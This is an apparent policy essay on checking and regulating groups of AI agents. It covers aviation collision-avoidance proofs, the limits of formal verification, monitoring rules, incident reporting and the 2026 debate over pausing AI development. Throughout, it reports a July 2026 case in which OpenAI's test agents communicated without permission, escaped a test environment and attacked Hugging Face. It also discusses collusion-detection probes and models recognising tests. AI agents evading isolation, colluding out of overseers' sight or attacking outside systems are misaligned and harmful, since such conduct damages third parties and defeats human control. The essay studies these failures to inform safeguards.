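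The unit's logic is essentially a large table. Its developers described an encounter by a few quantities, such as the planes' relative height, how fast each is climbing, and the time until they come close horizontally. A near collision (within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) carried a very high penalty, and an unnecessary alert a low one. A program worked backwards from the possible outcomes to calculate the expected penalty for each piece of advice in each situation. In flight, the unit estimates the situation and looks up the advice with the lowest expected penalty.

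In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) worked out the positions and speeds at which each piece of advice to the pilot is safe, and proved the result with a theorem prover. The proof assumes that the pilot responds strongly enough and within a certain time, and that the other plane moves in certain ways. When they checked the advice table from a version still under development, they found situations where its advice conflicted with the theorem. The system's developers also tested it in flight and in a very large number of simulated encounters.

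In aviation, the proofs established what was safe under stated assumptions and helped find faults before passengers depended on the system, but nobody proved that planes using it will never collide. This precedent supports checking a system before use, though not requiring full proof of its safety first.

The comparison with language models is weak in most other respects. The table takes a handful of numbers as input, its output comes from a short list, and it doesn't change during a flight. The motion of planes also follows well-known equations. A language model accepts any text, may answer the same question differently each time, and may change when its provider updates it. No equations predict the text it will receive, such as the wording of a supplier's email.

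Neural networks are hard to verify even when they do the same task as a lookup table. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked small networks trained to replace the lookup table in the drone version of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had five inputs and 300 units, and some properties took hours or days to check. A large language model has billions of parameters, and nobody has a precise description of correct behaviour for most of what it does.

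But the software around a language model can be much like ACAS X. The gate in the payment tool has three states for each invoice and a short list of possible verdicts, and it can stay fixed while the agents change. Aviation is therefore a reasonable precedent for requiring proofs about gates, locks and message channels before use, though it gives little support for requiring a proof that the approver has good judgement.

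The 2002 collision over Überlingen, which killed 71 people, also shows why the check has to cover the whole group. Each plane carried a unit of an earlier collision-avoidance system. The units told one crew to climb and the other to descend, which would have separated the planes. But an air traffic controller, who didn't know about this advice, had told the first crew to descend. That crew obeyed the controller and the other obeyed its unit, so both planes descended. The two units had coordinated correctly with each other, but there was no clear rule, understood by everyone, about whether the unit or the controller took priority.

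### What a proof leaves out

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols and that the most worrying threats are too complicated to describe accurately enough in symbols. Proving that an AI system will not help to cause an epidemic, for instance, would require detailed models of biology and human behaviour, and data about the current state of the world that nobody has. Somebody would also have to keep inspecting the physical system to check that it still matched the model.

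Proofs in computer security have failed in this way before. Researchers had proved that a central part of WPA2, the standard that protects most Wi-Fi networks, kept its keys secret. In 2017, Vanhoef and Piessens published an attack that let someone nearby decrypt traffic by tricking a device into installing the same key twice. The proof was correct and the key remained secret, but the proof did not model when a device should install the key.

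Dalrymple and colleagues accept that their guarantee is relative to the world model. The disagreement is about how much such a guarantee is worth. A simple bound makes this clearer. Harm can occur only if the world model is wrong, the specification fails to rule out the harm, or the system violates the specification even though the model is right. Therefore:

P(harm) ≤ P(wrong model) + P(incomplete specification) + P(violation if both are right)

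Suppose a proof limits the last term to one in a million, but there is a 5% chance that the model is wrong and a 5% chance that the specification is incomplete. The bound on the chance of harm is then just over 10%. The true chance may be far lower, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm, but a certificate listing only "one in a million" would be seriously misleading.

AI has weakened one traditional objection, that proofs cost too much. Klein and colleagues (2009) needed about 11 person-years to verify the 8,700 lines of code in seL4, a small operating-system kernel, not counting work on general tools. AI models can now write long proofs that Lean accepts, including proofs of famous open problems, and can help repair a coordination protocol within minutes, as TraceFix did. A verification requirement that would have been far too expensive for a payment tool ten years ago may now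 be affordable.

Making proofs easier to produce affects only the last term in the bound, though. Even if that term fell to zero, the bound would still be 10%. Lean can verify that a proof is correct whether a person or an AI wrote it, but it can't detect that the company's rule omits withdrawn approvals. Language models still make many mistakes when they translate requirements into formulas. An AI could reduce the other two terms by searching for missing channels or proposing awkward cases for people to judge, but the assurance would then depend on a search that may miss something, much as in testing.

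This is good enough for narrow rules, such as a ban on unapproved payments, because people can agree on what counts as one and engineers can list the ways to reach the bank. But the second term may be close to 100% for a rule like "do no serious harm". The case for mandatory proof is therefore strong for particular pieces of software and weak for an AI system as a whole.

### Learning from use, resilience and false assurance

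A strict requirement could also prevent companies from collecting the evidence they need. OpenAI has long defended gradual deployment, arguing that it lets companies and the public learn from real use. Anthropic's experience gives this argument some support. It used data from a large number of real sessions to learn how rarely people reject their agents' requests, and a laboratory test would probably have overstated the rejection rate. A regulator that demanded complete evidence before any use might never receive it.

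The argument holds for frequent, limited mistakes but not for rare, severe ones. If a group of agents makes one serious mistake in a million runs, a small release will probably not reveal it. The July attack also counts against gradual deployment, since the agents damaged an outside company before the main model had any customers. Gradual deployment protects outsiders only if the developer also applies it to internal tests, increasing the number of agents and their access in steps.

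Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit damage when something goes wrong and to recover from it. They doubt that policymakers can foresee the important dangers well enough to block them in advance. They also warn that restricting powerful AI to a few approved companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They argue that governments should invest in better cyberdefence, incident reporting and the ability to respond, which would also help against attacks by people.

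The July events give some support to relying on resilience. Hugging Face detected the break-in and made it public before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. But this approach lets the company that creates the risk pass the cost of protection to everyone else. California objects in its complaint that people and businesses with computers on the internet should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. Small organisations may be unable to afford that protection. Resilience is a good reason not to depend entirely on prior checks, but it does not justify letting a laboratory run 1,200 hacking agents without any such checks.

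Checks before deployment can make matters worse if people trust them too much. In 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) concluded that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed from the start that it was safe because it had flown for decades, and that they had missed the danger that caused the fire. The safety case did harm by leading people to believe that someone had looked for such dangers.

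The same could easily happen with AI. A developer that has spent a year on a model will want its safety case to succeed, and the reviewer may lack the time or access to find its flaws. A partial remedy is to pay an independent team to argue that the system is unsafe, and to give that team access to the real system. Regulators could also require the safety case to list its assumptions and the observation that would disprove each one. For example, the assumption that no agent can send a message to another becomes false once two agents use the same service for installing software.

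Cost remains an objection even if proofs become cheap, because someone has to write the specification, build a realistic test environment and keep both up to date. A start-up can't spread that cost over millions of customers as a large company can. SB 53 addresses this by placing its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but a small company that gives its agents access to a bank can still do a lot of damage.

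### Making the check fit the risk

A requirement doesn't have to treat every group of agents alike. In the earlier example, a €50,000 check was worthwhile because it reduced the risk of a €500,000 loss. If the payment tool caps total losses at €50,000, the same check saves only €7,500 on average and is no longer worth its cost. Limiting what the agents can do is often a better use of money than trying to prove that they will behave well. A regulator or a company could therefore set conditions by permission level, for example:

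| What the group may do | Worst likely result | Condition before it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoices and draft payments for an employee, with no way to send data out | Wasted time and bad drafts | Ordinary tests |
| Make payments of up to €100 each and €50,000 in total | A limited financial loss | A tested gate, a monitor and a working stop control |
| Make payments of any size and change suppliers' bank details | Large losses, partly for others | A proof of the gate and its protocol, an expert review of the rules, and an independent test of the whole group |
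| Run hacking tools on computers that share a network | Damage to outside organisations | An independent check of the isolation, and monitoring that can stop every agent |

The condition in the last row would have applied to ExploitGym, even though OpenAI was only running a test. Such conditions depend on what agents can reach, so public release doesn't need a separate rule.

Rules could also become stricter as the number of agents grows, because some failures appear only in large groups. A sensible rule would count together all agents that can affect one another through any shared resource, so that a company couldn't describe 1,000 agents as ten separate groups of 100 when they all write to the same disk. By that definition, OpenAI's tens of thousands of "isolated" agents formed one very large group. A limit based on the number of agents works better as an addition to permission levels than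 as a replacement for them, since three agents with a bank password may be able to do more harm than 10,000 that can only write proofs.

Staged release applies the same idea over time, with limits that rise only if the evidence from each stage is good enough. The developer must also be able to lower the limits, so it should decide in advance which findings would require going back a stage. This doesn't work for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded. Those models need the full check before their first release.

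Mandatory monitoring would let companies deploy agents without proofs about their behaviour, provided somebody can see what the agents do and stop them. The details would matter more than the requirement. OpenAI had chain-of-thought monitoring in July but had mostly not applied it to research tests, so it could truthfully have said that it monitored its agents. A useful rule would specify which agents the monitoring must cover, how quickly staff must respond, and how often outsiders must test it with attacks its developers have not seen. Companies should also have to publish the false-alarm rate, since staff are likely to ignore a monitor whose alarms are usually false.

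Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend a similar middle position. Lawmakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to avoid both risks by letting companies design their own safety practices, requiring them to disclose the evidence, and giving government a role in verifying it. Verification is currently the weak part. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Singer and colleagues also say that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

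Arnold and Llerena have a detailed proposal for the second problem. They would require companies to report loss of control and model theft even when nobody was hurt, as well as other events that are unexpected or reveal a failure of safety or security. The duty would also cover models that are not public. To keep the burden low, a company could send a short notice while still dealing with an incident and a full report later, and could report minor events periodically and anonymously. They also want minimum standards for risk assessments, because a company that has to report only what its assessments find has a reason to assess less.

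Under such a rule, OpenAI would probably have had to report the events of late May or June, when its staff first saw agents communicating without permission. A regulator might not have understood the danger any better than OpenAI's staff did, but it could have asked other laboratories whether they had seen the same thing, which no single company can easily do.

A company's reports also leave out whatever it failed to notice or prefers not to mention. Arnold and Llerena therefore want authorities to have investigative powers, with outside auditors to help gather the facts. METR and Redwood could investigate the July attack only on terms that OpenAI accepted, which excluded whether its safeguards were adequate. California's attorney general issued subpoenas, but according to the complaint, OpenAI answered with public material and a few dozen redacted messages. An investigator would need the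 right to preserve complete logs immediately, because a company's selection of transcripts may omit the agents that matter.

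## Whether development should be paused

When a group of agents fails a safety check, somebody has to decide whether to stop one test, one product launch, all large groups of agents, or the training of more capable models. People call all of these a pause, although they differ greatly in cost and in who has to agree to them.

### Four things called a pause

The mildest kind of pause stops one workload, such as a test or a training run, and a company can do it without consulting its competitors. OpenAI's 30-minute rule can lead to such a pause. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company also halted all use of the research model responsible for most of the attack. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the attack had forced the company to pause its model training.

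A company or a government can also hold back a single release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that testing be mandatory and that a failed test could block a release. The US government already had some influence over releases. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities.

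A moratorium on large agent deployments would forbid groups of agents above a certain size or with certain permissions. It would address the risks of multi-agent systems most directly, but no prominent proposal centres on one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, comes closest. He gives the "swarm" that attacked Hugging Face as one of his two reasons for slowing down, but his plan concerns how fast companies make models more capable, not how many agents they run together. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* defines AI broadly enough to cover a group of agents, but it targets superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

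A halt to training would leave a gap, because companies could still run existing models in ever larger groups. A worldwide ban on training new models that began on 7 July would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI had already trained the models involved. A limit of 100 agents per group might have prevented it, but only if OpenAI had counted all the agents that shared a service as one group. The same limit would also have ruled out using 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem.

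The most far-reaching proposals would halt or slow work on AI models more capable than today's best. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, propose halting development until it can proceed without catastrophic risks. Amodei wants slower progress, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". According to the blog Noahpinion, the biggest question in this debate is whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI.

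### What "Pacing the Frontier" asks for

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They argue that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Society may therefore need "the option to buy time". But competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone down together do not exist. The signatories ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop those tools.

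They do not ask anyone to pause or slow down now. They also don't specify what the tools should be, how much danger would justify using them, or what would end a slowdown. An opinion piece in Deseret News (2026) described the request as a call to slow development until people can ensure control of the models, which goes well beyond the text.

Some signatories do want a slowdown. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, does not know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary but thinks it would be negligent to have no plan for one. The statement distinguishes preparing for a slowdown from carrying one out, so signing it does not imply support for a pause. Mowshowitz, who quotes both signatories in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, considers this distinction one of the statement's main strengths.

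The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, as well as Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) gives 1,134 signatures on the first day. The statement's website listed 1,171 on 29 July, and Deseret News reported 1,376 on 12 August, at least a quarter of them anonymous. In an early tally quoted by Mowshowitz, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. The staff numbers came from LinkedIn, and many employees had probably not seen the statement yet.

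Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. OpenAI did so cautiously, saying that the world may need to slow AI's progress "at some point in the future". Axios reports that, according to Altman, the company also helped shape the wording. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the result was too soft and would have preferred an option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz agrees with Soares on the substance but thinks the word "stop" would have lost a lot of signatures.

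In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. It asked laboratories and outside experts to use the time to agree on safety protocols. The laboratories continued training. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support.

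| Statement | Request | What would end the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | The passage of time, at least six months |
| October 2025 | Prohibit the development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support |
| July 2026 | Develop tools for slowing automated AI development | Nothing specified, since it imposes no restriction |

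Under the 2023 statement, those who want to continue the pause have to argue for an extension when the fixed period ends, whereas the 2025 prohibition requires those who want to build superintelligence to persuade scientists and the public first.

### The argument for a pause

The main argument for halting or slowing frontier development has three premises:

1. AI's capabilities are growing faster than people's ability to check AI systems.
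2. A single failure of a sufficiently capable system could be irreversible.
3. Extra time would let the checks catch up.

Proponents of a pause conclude that developers should stop or slow down until verification and monitoring have caught up. This conclusion depends on the unstated assumption that a pause would do less harm than it prevents, and most objections target that assumption.

A safety researcher at Google DeepMind who goes by Xerxes argues well for the first premise, writing that people can test whether an AI behaves well but "cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters." Evidence from testing supports this, since models sometimes recognise tests, and their written reasoning may be getting less informative. However, AI has made some checks much easier, especially proofs about ordinary software. Amodei replies to pessimists that the right choices about training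 and safeguards can make the risks very small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei mostly asserts this rather than arguing for it.

For the second premise, Soares compares AI to a bridge that the authorities would close immediately if some experts gave it a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation and others gave it more than 90%. Amodei, more specifically, thinks that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a swarm as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one person's forecast, and even that damage might be repairable. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that President Trump says such fears concern things that won't happen. It is hard to be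 so confident after the July attack, in which agents broke out of a test and into other companies' systems, but that attack doesn't show that an irreversible version is close.

Amodei also makes the best case for the third premise. He thinks the 2023 letter made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying them to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so he expects even one or two extra years of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

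A few months of research can improve the detection of collusion. NARCBench appeared in April 2026, and by November Mohsin and Rahman had exposed a serious weakness in its probes and developed a better one, though it still missed more than half of the attempts. But extra time helps only if people use it. OpenAI had about six weeks between the first sighting of a message board in May and the July attack, and its staff spent part of that time deciding that a test could continue.

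### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that rivals would carry on. Axios describes the laboratories' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be safer if all slowed down but each does better by racing. Suppose two laboratories value the possible outcomes like this, with A's value first:

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
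| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Racing gets A 4 instead of 3 if B slows down, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by slowing down. A law can change this by penalizing racing. If the penalty is F and inspectors detect racing with probability q, the expected penalty is q × F, and slowing down becomes the better choice once q × F is greater than 1. With a penalty of 2, inspectors would have to catch more than half of all violations.

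The dilemma is less severe if a laboratory expects to be harmed by racing, because it may then be willing to slow down as long as it trusts the others to do the same. John Strand, who runs a security company, told TechRadar that a slowdown works only if each side believes the other will slow down too.

The United States and China have little trust in each other. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying the US is ahead and should stay ahead. Amodei responds that export controls can hold China back while American companies take more care, and Mowshowitz agrees that the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. But a plan that depends on keeping China behind gives China little reason to join. China's foreign ministry dismissed the calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". Ball suggests starting with an agreement between just the two countries, which would at least reduce the number of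 parties that have to trust each other.

Governments willing to pause development would still need to know whether others were complying, and *Pacing the Frontier* acknowledges that the tools for checking this are missing. Scher and colleagues want to limit the computation used in training and track AI chips to check compliance. Mowshowitz points to related MIRI research, which found that a model's activations can be reproduced exactly if its operator reports enough information. An inspector could rerun a sample of the declared work and compare the results. This could expose a false declaration about a known computer but not a hidden data centre.

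A moratorium on large groups of agents would be even harder to verify. Ten thousand agents working together use the same kind of chips as ten thousand customers' separate agents, so an inspector would also have to see their messages and shared files. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, much as regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. These evaluators could see such messages and files, but only at companies that let them in.

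Another objection is that safety research needs capable models to study. This was a strong argument in 2023, and Amodei made it well with his comparison to bacteria. It is weaker now because a halt to training would leave researchers with the current models, whose behaviour they are far from understanding. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would preserve access to current, safe applications. The objection still holds for failures that appear only in more capable models, because researchers would be unable to study them.

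A pause would also delay AI's benefits. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, a year's delay would lead to many more deaths. Mowshowitz replies that restrictions should apply to frontier development, not to drug discovery or self-driving cars. That would protect much of the benefit, but it would still delay cures that need a more capable model.

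Finally, a pause could end without producing better methods, or never end because no method is ever good enough. An OpenAI employee known as viemccoy signed the statement but promised to fight a system of "endless unachievable gates".

### What would end a pause

Whether the conditions for ending a pause can be met depends on what the pause covers. If OpenAI stops one test after finding that its agents can communicate, it can set a clear condition for restarting. Engineers have to close the route the agents used, replay the recorded failure to confirm that it no longer happens, and prove that no agent in the revised design can read what another has written. The proof would cover only the routes included in the model of the design, but the other two steps and a monitor reduce the risk from routes the engineers missed. The methods in this reference cover all three steps and the monitor.

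Before lifting a moratorium on large groups of agents, a regulator could require a proof that the gates and locks work correctly, a working stop control, and a monitor that passes a blind test. For example, outsiders could stage 300 independent attacks of kinds the developer has not seen. If the monitor caught all of them, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate for such attacks would be about 1%. The regulator would also have to cap the false-alarm rate. These conditions are demanding but achievable in principle. So far, the evidence comes mostly from much smaller groups. TraceFix's protocols had at most seven agents, and *Airlock*'s stress test had 63.

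A halt to frontier development is much harder to end on the basis of evidence. Suppose the condition is that a group of agents running on the next model causes a catastrophe in fewer than one in a million runs. None of the available methods could show this:

- A proof would need a precise definition of a catastrophe and an accurate model of the world, and nobody has either.
- Testing would take about three million independent runs of the whole group without a failure. With 100 sealed environments and one run a day in each, the test would take about 82 years, and it would prove little if the agents recognised it as a test.
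- Monitors and probes can catch some bad behaviour, but nobody knows how much they miss when agents behave in new ways.

Timing is also a problem, because all these methods except proof examine a model that already exists, while a halt to training would have to end before anyone could build the next one. The evidence for ending the halt would have to come from weaker models, and the worry is that stronger ones will behave differently.

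The 2025 statement avoids this difficulty by relying on scientific consensus instead of a particular test. Scientists can consider many kinds of evidence, but their estimates of the risk are now so far apart that they may never agree. Amodei wants third-party evaluators to confirm that companies have taken adequate time to align and safeguard their models, which leaves open how much time is adequate.

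A better option might be a slowdown with a fixed review date and measurable goals, such as a maximum miss rate on unseen attacks. If developers did not meet the goals, the slowdown would continue for another fixed period, until another review. Meeting the goals would show that the checks had improved by an agreed amount, but not that the next model is safe. The tests would also have to stay secret and change often, because developers who want to resume training would have an incentive to prepare for them.

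### Responses up to December 2026

In mid-September, Altman and Elon Musk joined Amodei in calling for slower development. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) describes this as a rare moment of agreement among the laboratories but notes that other forces still favour acceleration. One is money, since Axios estimates that about 40% of the stock market depends on expectations about AI.

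The Trump administration chose self-regulation. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". It sets out four layers of checks, including evaluators from outside the company and independent oversight at board level (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". The White House also took steps towards a hotline with China for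 reporting AI incidents. This is far from a joint slowdown, but it could help build the trust a slowdown would need.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic has since chosen on its own to delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is some evidence against the claim that no laboratory can slow down alone. But six weeks is about a ninth of the shorter period that he said could greatly reduce the risk, and Anthropic itself decides when the delay ends.

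The company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. If such a model appeared every 90 days, the wait would slow that research by at most about 16%, and probably less, because older models could continue the work.

In his November essay, Amodei outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Puel (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l’IA* that Amodei wants Congress to impose the same kind of brake on all of Anthropic's competitors. In the prisoner's dilemma, this brake would be the penalty that makes slowing down worthwhile, but only for companies subject to American law. Amodei also wants states to remain free to adopt stricter rules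 in most areas, and Mowshowitz agrees.
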